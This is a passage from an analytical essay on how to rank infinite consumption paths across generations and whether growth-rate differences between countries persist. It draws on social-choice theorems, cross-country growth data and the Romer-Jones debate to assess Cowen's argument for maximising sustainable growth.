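Paths can be ranked without numerical scores, just as a dictionary orders words without giving them numbers. Svensson's *Equity Among Generations* (1980) proved that there are complete rankings satisfying both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. The proof starts with the comparisons that those conditions settle. One path is better than another if, after some reshuffle of finitely many generations, it is better by the Pareto principle. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a theorem from set theory guarantees that some complete ranking extends these comparisons consistently to every pair.

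Paths A and B are one of the pairs that the two conditions do not rank. B's first year, with consumption of 0.5, is worse than every year on A, so no reshuffle makes B better by the Pareto principle. B is better than A in every year after the 69th, so no finite reshuffle makes A better either. Some of the complete rankings therefore put A above B and others put B above A, and knowing that these rankings exist gives no reason to choose between them.

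The theorem that fills the gaps depends on the Axiom of Choice, which lets mathematicians assume that one item can be picked from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this dependence is unavoidable, since the weaker axiom that suffices for almost all of formal economics is not enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a specific ranking and prove that it meets the conditions. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by showing that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and some outside it.

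Zame also claimed that any ranking of this kind must treat the two paths in almost every pair as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, found an error in his argument for this and showed that some of these rankings place one path strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's other results survive the correction, so a government still could not use such a ranking to compare paths.

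Economists have tried to avoid this problem by weakening the Pareto principle, so that a path must rank higher only when many generations gain. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) collects the results. Requiring a higher ranking only when infinitely many generations gain does not help. An explicit formula exists if a higher ranking is required only when the share of generations that gain stays above some fixed minimum in the long run, and if welfare can take only finitely many levels. If welfare can take infinitely many levels, no formula meets even this requirement. A society that grows for ever would need infinitely many levels, unless its people stopped benefiting from growth.

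Another approach is to replace finite anonymity with a concern for inequality. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives an explicit ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and favours any change that narrows the gap between two generations by helping the worse-off one. The ranking works if every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest member, as when welfare comes in whole units from zero upwards. To compare two paths, start with the lowest level and go through the generations in order until one of them is at that level on one path but above it on the other. The path on which that generation is higher wins. If there is no such generation, move up to the next level. Path A beats path B because B's first people are poorer than anybody on A. The rule also favours earlier generations, since if one generation must be at the lowest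 level, the path on which that generation comes later ranks higher.

### Comparing running totals

The overtaking criterion ranks one path above another if, from some date on, the first path's running total of welfare stays above the second's. It cannot rank every pair of paths. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a version in 1965, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a way to ask which path is best without asking whether infinite totals exist. Earlier generations count fully, and swapping finitely many generations changes the running totals only up to the last date involved.

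The table shows B's running total minus A's.

| Years counted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −22 | −23.9 |
| 100 | −19 | −23.3 |
| 200 | +61 | −11.7 |
| 500 | +903 | −0.67 |
| 1,000 | +4,307 | −0.005 |

At η = 1, B's running total passes A's after about 139 years and stays ahead, so B is better. This supplies the missing justification for saying that B wins because its total grows faster. At η = 2, A's running total is ahead at every date, so the criterion ranks A above B. But A's lead peaks at 25 units after 69 years and then shrinks towards zero, so their infinite totals are equal. The encyclopedia says that overtaking agrees with ordinary utilitarianism whenever the totals are finite, but the two disagree in a tie like this one. Zame lists a stricter version that requires the lead to stay above some fixed positive amount, and under that version neither path is better.

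At η = 1, the overtaking criterion ranks steadily growing paths first by growth rate and then, if the rates are equal, by starting level. No formula can give paths scores that match this ranking. If one could, then for each growth rate a path starting at 2 would score higher than a path starting at 1, and the gap between their scores would lie below the gaps for all higher growth rates. There would be a separate gap for every growth rate, which is impossible for the reason Basu and Mitra gave. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves the general result that no social welfare function preserves the overtaking criterion.

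Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object that overtaking depends on the order in which people live. Suppose there are two endless groups of people, the Reds and the Blues, whose lives are either good (1) or bad (0). In outcome w the Reds have good lives and the Blues bad ones, and in outcome v the reverse is true. If two Reds are born for every Blue, the running total in w keeps pulling further ahead, so overtaking ranks w above v. If two Blues are born for every Red, it ranks v above w, even though the same people live the same lives and only the order of their births has changed. This should make people uneasy if they reject discounting for Ramsey's reason, that the date of a life does not affect its value.

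Goodman and Lederman propose a condition called permutation invariance, under which rearranging everybody's welfare in the same way in both outcomes does not change how the outcomes compare. Exchanging the Reds' lives with the Blues' turns w into v and v into w, so if either were better than the other, it would also be worse. The two cannot be equally good either. If they were, making one Red's life bad in w would produce an outcome worse than w by the Pareto principle, and so worse than v. But the remaining lucky Reds and the lucky Blues are still two endless groups, so another exchange swaps this new outcome with v, which means it would also be better than v. Anyone who accepts permutation invariance and the Pareto principle must therefore accept that some outcomes, including w and v, cannot be ranked against each other.

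The objection is strong against overtaking when good and bad lives alternate for ever, but weaker against comparisons of steady growth. Goodman and Lederman study a rule that adds up all the gains and losses and ranks two outcomes only if the order of adding does not affect the result. At η = 1, B is behind A for 69 years and then ahead by a growing margin, so the sum is infinite in any order, and B is better. At η = 2, the early losses and later gains are both 25 units, so they cancel in any order, and the paths tie. Goodman and Lederman proved that this rule ranks every pair that any rule satisfying their conditions could rank, but the proof covers only outcomes in which welfare takes finitely many levels. Welfare on a growing path takes infinitely many, so other acceptable rules might rank such paths differently.

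### The long-run average

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, keeps continuity and gives each path a numerical score, but weakens the Pareto principle. The score is the average welfare of the first T generations as T grows without limit. Swapping any finite number of generations leaves it unchanged. The weaker principle requires a path to rank higher only if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. If every generation gains but the gains shrink towards zero, the score may stay the same.

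Long-run average welfare is nearly useless for comparing growth rates. When a path's welfare tends towards some level, its long-run average equals that level. At η = 2, welfare on every growing path tends towards the same ceiling, so a path growing at 0.1 per cent a year scores the same as one growing at 10 per cent. The criterion does separate growth from stagnation, because welfare under constant consumption stays at a fixed level below the ceiling. At η = 1 there is no ceiling, and every growing path has an infinite average. Nakamura considers only paths on which welfare stays within fixed limits.

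Some of those paths have no long-run average either. If one good generation is followed by two bad ones, then four good ones, then eight bad ones and so on, the share of good generations keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds, so the average never settles. Nakamura shows how to extend the criterion to such paths, and also shows that different sets of reasonable conditions lead to different rankings.

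When the long-run average of welfare exists, it equals the limit of a discounted average as the discount rate δ falls to zero. Zame's list of criteria includes a finer one, under which one path is better than another if its discounted total is higher at every sufficiently low positive rate. At η = 2 this criterion ranks A above B. Their totals are equal when δ is zero, but A's is higher at any positive rate because its advantage comes first.

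### Ranking paths by growth rate alone

Read literally, Cowen's instruction to maximise sustainable growth ranks paths only by their long-run growth rates. This seems to avoid these difficulties, because anyone can say which of two growth rates is larger. The ranking involves no discounting. It also satisfies finite anonymity, since swapping finitely many generations does not affect the long-run rate, but it violates the Pareto principle.

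If everyone on path A consumed twice as much in every year, consumption would still grow by 1 per cent a year. The growth-rate rule would therefore rank the doubled path no higher than the original, although every generation would prefer it. At η = 1, the doubling adds 0.69 units to every generation's welfare, so the rule violates even Nakamura's weak version of the Pareto principle.

The obvious repair is to rank paths by growth rate first, and by level when growth rates are equal. Among steadily growing paths, this rule satisfies the Pareto principle and gives the same ranking as overtaking at η = 1. It is therefore utilitarian, and depends on the claim that every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. It also gives level effects almost no weight. A reform that made everybody ten times richer for ever would rank below one that raised the growth rate by a thousandth of a percentage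 point, although people would be poorer under the second reform for about 230,000 years.

In her work on sustainable development in the 1990s, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky described the underlying fault, which she called dictatorship of the future. A ranking has this fault if changing the welfare of any finite number of generations, however drastically, never reverses a strict preference. Ranking by long-run growth alone is one example. If everyone on path B lived in misery for its first thousand years and growth then resumed at 2 per cent, the path would still rank above A. Ranking by the long-run average has the same fault. Under the repaired rule, the welfare of finitely many generations still cannot outweigh a difference in growth rates.

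Discounting has the opposite fault, a dictatorship of the present. Once one path ranks above another, there is a date after which no change in welfare can reverse the ranking. If yearly welfare lies between 0 and 1 and the discount rate δ is 1 per cent, all welfare after year 461 adds up to less than one full year of welfare now. *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (1993) criticises discounting on similar grounds, citing species extinction and nuclear waste, whose worst effects may come so late that discounting gives them almost no weight.

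Chichilnisky's own criterion avoids both dictatorships by adding a discounted total to a measure of welfare in the very long run. At η = 2, it ranks A above B. Both paths approach the ceiling, so their long-run scores are equal, and A has the higher discounted total at any positive δ. The long-run score therefore counts against a path that stagnates, but not against one that only grows more slowly.

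Her criterion can also lead to endless delay. Suppose a fishing community gets 6 units of welfare a year from a depleted lake. If it fished less for ten years, it would get 4 units a year during that time and 8 a year for ever afterwards. With δ at 10 per cent, the discounted loss over the ten years is larger than the discounted gain that follows, so waiting another year to start always raises the discounted total. Waiting does not lower the long-run score, as long as the community starts some day. Each delay is therefore an improvement, but never starting may be the worst choice because it does lower the long-run score.

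Other criteria also limit the power of the present. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Long, 2007) combines a discounted total with the welfare of the worst-off generation, which counts in favour of path A. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* describes a class of rankings that satisfy Chichilnisky's main conditions. They are based on the principle that if the present generation is better off than every later one, it does not make things worse by giving up some welfare to benefit all of them, as long as it remains better off than they are. On a growing path the present generation is the poorest, so this principle gives it no reason to make a sacrifice.

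### How much would the growth-rate rule make people save?

The demands of the growth-rate rule are clearest in Arrow's economy, where the growth rate is the share of income saved times the return on saving. With a return of 5 per cent, people who save half their income have growth of 2.5 per cent a year, and people who save 99 per cent have growth of 4.95 per cent. If both groups start with an income of 100, the first consumes 50 in the first year and the second consumes 1. The second group's consumption takes about 160 years to catch up.

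The growth-rate rule nevertheless favours the heavy savers. It ranks saving 99.9 per cent above saving 99 per cent, though people who save 99.9 per cent start with a tenth of the consumption and take about 5,100 years to catch up. There is no best plan, just as there was none for total welfare when η was 1 and δ was zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same economy to calculate how much people should save to maximise total welfare, taking η and δ from three studies of climate change. The table adds the growth-rate rule for comparison.

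| | η | δ | Share of income saved | Yearly growth | First year's consumption, from an income of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (1992) | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 3.3% | 33 |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 1 | 3% | 40% | 2.0% | 60 |
| Stern (2007) | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 4.9% | 2 |
| Growth rate alone | Any | Any | As near 100% as possible | Just under 5% | Almost nothing |

The encyclopedia calls Stern's 98 per cent "outlandish", and the growth-rate rule goes beyond it whatever the value of η. A higher η protects early generations in a utilitarian sum by giving more weight to the poor, but it doesn't affect a growth rate.

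Cowen's limits on growth might include a right to subsistence, which would stop people from starving but would not remove the pressure to defer consumption. Suppose subsistence costs 20 out of a starting income of 100. People who aimed to save 99.9 per cent of their income would live at subsistence for about 110 years, until a thousandth of their income was enough to live on. Aiming for 99.99 per cent would extend this to about 156 years, and the rule would rank that path higher.

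### Arrow's conditions across generations

One way to compare paths without adding up welfare is to let each generation rank them and then combine the rankings, as Arrow tried to do for voters. His proof narrows a decisive group down to a dictator, but with endless generations the narrowing need never end. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules for infinite populations meet all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. But for every way of dividing the generations into two endless groups, these rules must settle which group prevails when the two disagree, and nobody can specify all these choices without relying on something like the Axiom of Choice.

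In 1978 John Ferejohn and Talbot Page added a condition called stationarity, which Koopmans had used in his work on discounting. Stationarity requires that if two paths give the first generation the same outcome, removing that outcome and moving all later ones forward by one place does not change how the paths compare. Ferejohn and Page showed that stationarity and Arrow's other conditions together make the first generation a dictator.

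An example shows why the dictator cannot be a later generation. Suppose path X gives the first three generations 5, 9 and 3, and path Y gives them 5, 4 and 8. If the second generation were the dictator and cared only about its own outcome, X would rank above Y, because 9 is more than 4. Removing the shared 5 leaves 9 and 3 on X, and 4 and 8 on Y. Y would now rank above X, because the second outcome is 8 on Y and 3 on X, and this reversal violates stationarity. If the first generation is the dictator, it is indifferent between the original paths and prefers X after the change. Society can satisfy stationarity by preferring X in both cases, since the dictator's indifference between the original paths leaves society free to choose.

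Between paths A and B, a dictatorial first generation would choose A, where it has twice as much. Edward Packel later proved that if generations' preferences are unrestricted, no complete ranking satisfies both stationarity and the weak Pareto principle. Stationarity is the condition most open to doubt, because it requires the paths to be ranked by the same people's preferences before and after the change, even though the outcomes have moved to different generations. Someone who rejects it avoids Packel's result but is left with rules like Fishburn's, which nobody can state.

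### Samuelson's objection to maximising growth

Investors have argued over a similar rule since the 1950s. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of one's wealth to stake on each of a long series of favourable bets for the highest long-run growth rate. The answer is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth, or equivalently the geometric mean of the returns. Someone who does this will, with near certainty, eventually become and stay richer than anyone using an essentially different strategy.

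In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011, a reprint of a 1971 paper), Paul Samuelson rejected the belief that a long enough sequence of bets makes the growth-maximising strategy approximately best for everyone. The strategy is best for someone with logarithmic utility (η = 1), but no number of bets makes it best for others.

On an even-money bet with a 57 per cent chance of winning, the growth-maximising stake is 14 per cent of one's wealth, and after 700 such bets typical wealth has risen about 975-fold. Someone with η = 2 has welfare of −1/w when their wealth is w. Each bet multiplies 1/w by 1/1.14 if they win and by 1/0.86 if they lose. The average multiplier is 0.57/1.14 + 0.43/0.86 = 1, so their expected welfare after 700 bets is the same as if they had never bet. The small chance of ending up very poor cancels the large chance of becoming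 very rich. A stake of 7 per cent lowers the average multiplier to about 0.995, which over 700 bets moves their expected welfare about 97 per cent of the way to zero, its upper limit.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends the strategy for many practical uses but agrees with Samuelson on the theory. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulations, each starting with wealth of 1,000 and running through 700 favourable bets with an average gain of 14 per cent on the stake.

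| | Growth-maximising stakes | Half those stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Simulations that ended no richer than they began | 13% | 4.6% |

The economist Harry Markowitz replied to Samuelson with an argument much like the overtaking criterion. With probability 1, the growth-maximising investor eventually moves ahead for good, and Markowitz thought it reasonable to call that doing better in the long run. But he added that an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon need not choose that strategy. The first people on path B are in that position, because most of them will be dead by the time their path moves permanently ahead, after 69 years.

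## Do differences in growth rates last?

A growth gap of one percentage point has to last 110 years to make one society three times as rich as another. Countries' growth rates often differ by more than a point over a decade or two, but the argument from compounding depends on the same society staying ahead for much longer, and economists have good data on whether countries do.

### How well does one decade predict the next?

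*Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared growth in output per worker across 115 countries in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The correlation between countries' growth rates in one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3. It would be close to 1 if the same countries always grew fastest. Without Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, this persistence fell by half. The correlation was also low over longer periods, at 0.12 between one 30-year period and the next among 23 countries with figures back to 1870.

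*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) repeats the exercise with data up to 2010 for as many as 142 countries. The table summarises its correlations between countries' growth rates in different decades.

| Second decade begins | Pairs of decades | Range of correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years after the first | 5 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 20 years after | 4 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.19 |
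| 30 years after | 2 | −0.02 to 0.15 | 0.07 |

Countries that grow unusually fast tend to fall back towards the average, a pattern called regression to the mean. In 2012 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast that China's income per person would grow by 6.6 per cent a year until 2030. Pritchett and Summers pointed out that growth rates have historically averaged 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, so even 6 per cent for another two decades would be extremely rare. By the mid-2020s China's growth had slowed to about 5 per cent.

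Policy could still be important over a century even if growth rates are only weakly correlated between decades. Easterly and colleagues considered a model in which each country has a constant underlying growth rate, and luck raises or lowers its actual growth each decade. If the correlation between decades is a third, policies and other lasting traits explain only 60 per cent of the differences in growth over 30 years, but 83 per cent over a century, because good and bad luck average out. This model would support Cowen's argument, but it implies that growth in the 1960s predicts growth in the 1990s as well as it predicts growth in the 1970s. The correlations in the table instead fall towards zero as the decades get further apart.

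Suppose a country starts at the average income and grows one percentage point a year faster than average for ten years. If that growth lead lasted, the country would be 2.7 times as rich as the average after a century. If luck explained two-thirds of the lead and the rest were permanent, it would be about 1.5 times as rich. If the lead shrank by 70 percent every decade, which is closer to the data, it would be only 1.15 times as rich, with nearly all of the gain in the first 30 years.

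These figures average over fast decades with different causes, many of them temporary. In the 1980s, a country whose export prices rose enough to be worth 1 per cent of its output each year grew about 0.85 percentage points faster. Good policy might have more lasting effects than good export prices, but Easterly and colleagues found that fast growth did not last even though the traits economists usually credit with it, such as schooling, did, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades.

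### One policy in two theories

Relative incomes are far more stable than growth rates. In the same study, the correlation between countries' incomes per person in 1960 and in 1988 was 0.92. One explanation is that lasting traits have level effects, meaning that they determine how rich a country is relative to others but have little effect on its long-run growth rate. Pritchett and Summers lean towards this view, which matches one side of a long dispute in growth theory.

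In endogenous growth theory, which dates from the 1980s, policy can permanently change the growth rate. The simplest example is Arrow's economy, where the growth rate equals the share of income saved times a constant return. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, growth comes from ideas instead of saving. Researchers build on existing knowledge, so a given number of them raises knowledge by the same percentage every year, and 50 per cent more researchers raise the growth rate by 50 per cent.

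In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950, while productivity growth had not risen at all. He proposed what economists now call semi-endogenous growth theory, in which new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In a simple version, if R researchers work with a stock of knowledge K, knowledge grows at the rate

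g = aR/K^β,

where a is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Romer's model is the case where β is zero. If β is above zero, growth can stay constant only if R rises as fast as K^β. When the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this means that the long-run growth rate is n/β. In the long run researchers cannot multiply faster than the population, so the growth rate of knowledge depends on population growth. Policy changes only the level.

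Suppose a country growing at 2 per cent a year raises its number of researchers by half by moving people into research, and permanently keeps the higher share. In Jones's version, let β be 1 and let the number of researchers grow by 2 per cent a year before and after this jump. The table compares income with and without the policy, ignoring the small loss of output from moving workers into research.

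| Years after the policy | Romer: income | Romer: growth rate | Jones: income | Jones: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 times | 3% | 1.09 times | 2.75% |
| 25 | 1.28 times | 3% | 1.20 times | 2.5% |
| 50 | 1.65 times | 3% | 1.32 times | 2.3% |
| 100 | 2.72 times | 3% | 1.43 times | 2.1% |
| 200 | 7.39 times | 3% | 1.49 times | 2.0% |

After ten years the two theories' predictions are almost the same, and ordinary surprises in growth would easily hide the difference. After a century the predictions differ greatly. In Romer's model the country passes Cowen's threshold of three times the income after 110 years, but in Jones's model it never gets beyond 1.5 times.

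The evidence on research favours Jones. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen. Their figures imply a β of about 3. With that value, the policy in the table would eventually raise income by only about 14 per cent, and tripling income would take about 30 times as many researchers. Jones also found that a trend line through American income per person from 1880 to 1929 predicts its level in the late 1980s very well, although schooling and research had expanded greatly in the meantime. If those changes had lasting effects on growth, income should have risen well above the line.

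Jones argued in 2002 that growth held steady for so long, even though it depends on population, because countries kept raising the share of people in research and the number of years people spent in school. He attributed 80 per cent of recent American growth to these changes and less than 20 per cent to the growth of world population. Neither change can continue for ever, since the share of people in research, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the number of researchers stops growing, growth in the model falls towards zero, and if their number shrinks, knowledge approaches a ceiling. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen predicted that world population will level off and then decline slightly. If he is right, Jones's theory implies that growth is unlikely to compound for many centuries, whatever governments do.

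Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, which is another reason to expect level effects. Easterly and colleagues describe a model in which technology in the leading countries grows at a rate g, and a follower closes a fraction m of its gap with them each year. The follower's technology eventually settles at a proportion m/(m+g) of the leaders'. If g and m are both 2 per cent, the proportion is one-half. A reform that raises m to 3 per cent increases the proportion to three-fifths, a gain of 20 per cent.

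The country's growth rate jumps from 2 to 3 per cent when the reform begins. It is still 2.6 per cent after ten years and 2.3 per cent after 20, and then it returns to 2 per cent. Anyone who measured only the first decade would think that the reform had permanently raised growth. In later work, Easterly reports that policies around the world have improved a great deal since the 1990s, and that growth has improved along with them. Easterly does not claim that the better policies caused the faster growth, and even if they did, the pattern would fit either a temporary or a permanent rise.

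The model has an exception that matters for Cowen, which is that countries producing a large share of the world's new technology affect g itself. Cowen replied to Kim that the relevant unit was the whole world, and that comparisons between countries cannot show how fast the world would have grown under different policies. They show only that countries sharing technology seldom pull away from one another for long. The case for a worldwide growth effect therefore depends on how the dispute between Romer and Jones is resolved.

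### Are poor countries catching up?

Differences in growth rates can last for generations, and rich countries grew faster than poor ones for a long time. Pritchett estimated in 1997 that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1990, an average growth gap of 1.3 percentage points a year.

In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) found that the relation between a country's income and its later growth has reversed. Between 1985 and 1995 richer countries tended to grow faster, and incomes diverged at 0.5 per cent a year. Between 2005 and 2015 poorer countries tended to grow faster, and incomes converged at 0.7 per cent a year. At that rate a country with a tenth of a rich country's income would grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster, but half of the gap, measured in logarithms, would remain after a century.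 Growth had slowed in the richest quarter of countries and sped up in the other three quarters.

Kremer and colleagues also found that the usual predictors of growth had become much weaker. In 1985, a country that scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of political rights tended to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. By 2005, the score predicted almost no difference in growth. They think that poor countries' policies may have improved enough for the remaining differences to matter less, or that the original findings were partly due to chance. Either way, their evidence counts against theories in which a country's policies permanently determine its growth rate.

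Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, reply that the apparent change comes from the statistical method. Suppose one country always returns to an income of about $40,000 after a shock and another always returns to about $4,000. Each converges to its own level, but the poorer country does not catch up with the richer one, so a comparison of rich and poor countries finds no convergence. When Acemoglu and Molina let each country have its own level, 88 per cent of countries showed convergence towards it, and the strength of this tendency had barely changed over the decades. Kremer and colleagues answer that a study of catching up should explain these permanent differences.

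Neither side of the dispute finds that growth gaps last, so it matters less for Cowen than it may seem. If Kremer and colleagues are right, leads are slowly shrinking. If Acemoglu and Molina are right, a country that changes its institutions moves to a new level of income and then stops gaining. Acemoglu and Molina report that democracy still has a large positive effect on income, which Acemoglu and other colleagues had earlier put at about 20 per cent after 25 years. That gain is well worth having, but it raises the level of income rather than its long-run growth rate.

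There is some evidence that growth in developing countries has become less volatile and more persistent since the 1990s, as Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian report in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*. A reply to sceptics published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, adds that 65 per cent of the countries that were poor in 1990 have since grown faster than the rich-country average, as have 82 per cent of middle-income countries. However, when Pritchett and Summers compared countries' growth rates in neighbouring decades, they found the weakest correlation, 0.24, between the 1990s and 2000s. Both findings can be true, since developing countries may all grow more steadily while the fastest-growing ones keep changing.

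Convergence may already have stalled. The development economists Paul and Sumner calculate that the Gini coefficient for average incomes across countries fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has hardly moved since. Weighting countries by population gives a much larger fall, which disappears if China and India are left out. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* reports that about half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with rich countries since 2019. According to its *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), developing economies other than China and India are heading for nearly a decade of lost progress.

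### How long does a lead last?

Wiblin and Cowen appeal to different evidence. Wiblin mentioned that income per person in some countries seems to have a unit root, meaning that each year's income is last year's income plus normal growth plus a surprise, and the economy has no tendency to return to its old trend. A recession that cuts income by 5 per cent then leaves the country permanently 5 per cent poorer than it would have been. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena found in 2008 that countries recover very little of the output they lose in financial crises, even after ten years. Wiblin inferred that small changes today might still affect incomes hundreds of thousands of years from now.

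A permanent loss is hard to distinguish from one that fades by half over 100 years when the data cover only about a century. *Econometric aspects of convergence* (Smith 2024) describes work by Müller, Stock and Watson on 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Some countries closed half of a gap in less than a century, while others showed practically no convergence in that time. Differences between countries can therefore last for many generations, but nobody can tell from these data whether they last for thousands of years.

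Cowen replied that countries that did well several hundred years ago still tend to do well, and mentioned a paper suggesting that a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps predict its prosperity today. There are large exceptions. In 2002 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that, among places colonised by Europeans, those that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer now.

Where early prosperity predicts later prosperity, this is better evidence for lasting differences in income levels than for lasting differences in growth rates. If two regions had been equally rich in the year 500 and one had grown half a percentage point a year faster ever since, it would now be about 1,800 times as rich as the other, and no two countries today are that far apart. Even a gap of a tenth of a point would have made it 4.5 times as rich. Most of today's income differences opened up in the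 last two centuries, so any growth gaps that lasted for the whole period must have been tiny.

Differences in growth rates have sometimes lasted a century. Pritchett, in a separate World Bank article, reports that growth between 1870 and 1980 averaged 1.84 per cent a year in the United States, 1.24 per cent in Britain and 2.64 per cent in Japan. Over that period, the ratio of American to British income rose by a factor of about 1.9, and the ratio of Japanese to American income rose by a factor of about 2.4. But Japan began far behind and was catching up, and since the early 1990s its income per person has mostly grown more slowly than America's.

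A permanent level effect can still be very valuable to someone who does not discount. If η is 1 and δ is zero, raising everyone's income by 5 per cent for 10,000 years adds about 700 times as much welfare as people lose by halving their consumption for one year. So Cowen could recommend investing heavily in the future even if policy never changed the long-run growth rate. But he could no longer claim that the comparison eventually becomes easy, because the lead would stay at 5 per cent.

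### How long can growth continue?

Whatever governments do, growth at today's rates must eventually end. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, calculated that if the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large after 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several times today's world economy. Robin Hanson, who reviewed Cowen's book, had made a similar argument in 2009, assuming that the economy doubles every 15 years and so becomes 10^200 times as large after 10,000 years.

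Growth does not have to use more matter. A good song takes no more atoms than a bad one, and better ideas could make the same materials thousands of times more valuable. But a factor of thousands is far short of 10^70, and it is hard to see what anyone could make from a single atom that would be worth more than everything people now produce.

The argument rules out steady growth for many thousands of years but has almost no bearing on the next 200. Cowen does not expect growth to last forever either. He told Wiblin that living standards will keep rising "not forever, but for the foreseeable future", and that growth comes in spurts, as when fossil fuels and machines transformed the economy and then added less to growth. His best guess is that humanity will last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. He gave this as a forecast, not as a reply to Hanson or Karnofsky, but it would answer their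 objection, because humanity would not run out of atoms in a few centuries. However, Cowen also argued from a horizon of 10,000 years, and there the objection applies in full, because growth of 2 per cent over that period would multiply income by 10^86.

A limit on income also changes the comparison between growth paths. Suppose nobody's consumption can exceed 1,000 times path A's starting level. Path A grows at 1 per cent and reaches the limit after 691 years. Path B starts at half of A's consumption, grows at 2 per cent, and reaches the limit after 380 years. The two paths are identical from year 691, so faster growth has only brought the same future forward, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a speed-up.

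With η at 1 and δ at zero, and without a limit, B was better than A however much its first people gave up. With the limit, B is better only if its first people give up less than about 94 per cent of their consumption. If the limit is ten times the starting level, the figure falls to 61 per cent. Path B, where people give up half, is still better in both cases. With a distant limit, a growth gap can therefore outweigh very large sacrifices, but not all sacrifices.

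### Cowen's own doubt

In the essay summarising his book, Cowen identifies its weakest point. He fears that "progress has a mean-reverting character", so that improvements turn out to be temporary. In that case, there might be no policy that promotes lasting growth, and efforts to pursue it would be futile.

He worries that civilisation may rise and then fall back, as many ancient Greeks believed. The data on countries support a milder kind of mean reversion, in which growth rates return to the average but a country keeps most of what it gained during its fast years. This is much less gloomy, and the world as a whole could go on getting richer. But it still undermines the argument from compounding, which depends on differences in growth rates lasting.

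Cowen answered the pessimists by calculating expected values. If decline has a probability of 37 per cent and progress 63 per cent, he told Wiblin, progress still dominates the sum because so much more is at stake. The same reasoning can help him against Jones. Suppose Romer's theory has a 10 per cent chance of being right and Jones's has a 90 per cent chance, and take the research policy from the table, with η at 1 and δ at zero. Over 200 years, the small chance of a permanent growth effect provides about a quarter of the policy's expected welfare gain. Over 500 years it provides more than two-fifths, although by then income in Romer's model would be about three million times today's, which is hard to take seriously.

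This is a respectable reason to spend more on research, but it depends on adding up welfare across possible futures, which people who reject utilitarian sums have no reason to accept. It also doesn't restore the easy comparison Cowen started with, because on these odds there is a nine in ten chance that the policy never makes any society more than 1.5 times as rich as it would have been.

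## What if faster growth also changes how long humanity lasts?

Every comparison between paths A and B has assumed that humanity lasts equally long on both. Faster growth could shorten or lengthen that time. Advanced societies can build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens, but they can also make vaccines and track asteroids. If faster growth shortens the future, fewer generations enjoy the higher living standards, and the loss may exceed the gains from compounding.

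### Value as the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord draws the future as a curve whose height v(t) is the value of humanity's situation in year t. The curve runs from now until humanity ends, τ years away. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals the average height v̄ multiplied by τ. Ord does not discount later years.

A utilitarian could let v(t) be the total welfare of everyone alive in year t, while a pluralist like Cowen could also include discovery or art. Ord requires only that value can be added up and that each part belongs to a particular time. This excludes some theories, such as one that judges the future by the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. The framework also leaves out rights.

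Ord describes several ways of changing the curve, and two of them correspond to level effects and growth effects. An advancement makes everything arrive earlier by δt, a length of time such as a year (unrelated to the discount rate δ), so the new curve is v(t + δt). A level effect is roughly an advancement. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, a one-off rise of 5 per cent lifts them to the level they would otherwise have reached about 2.5 years later.

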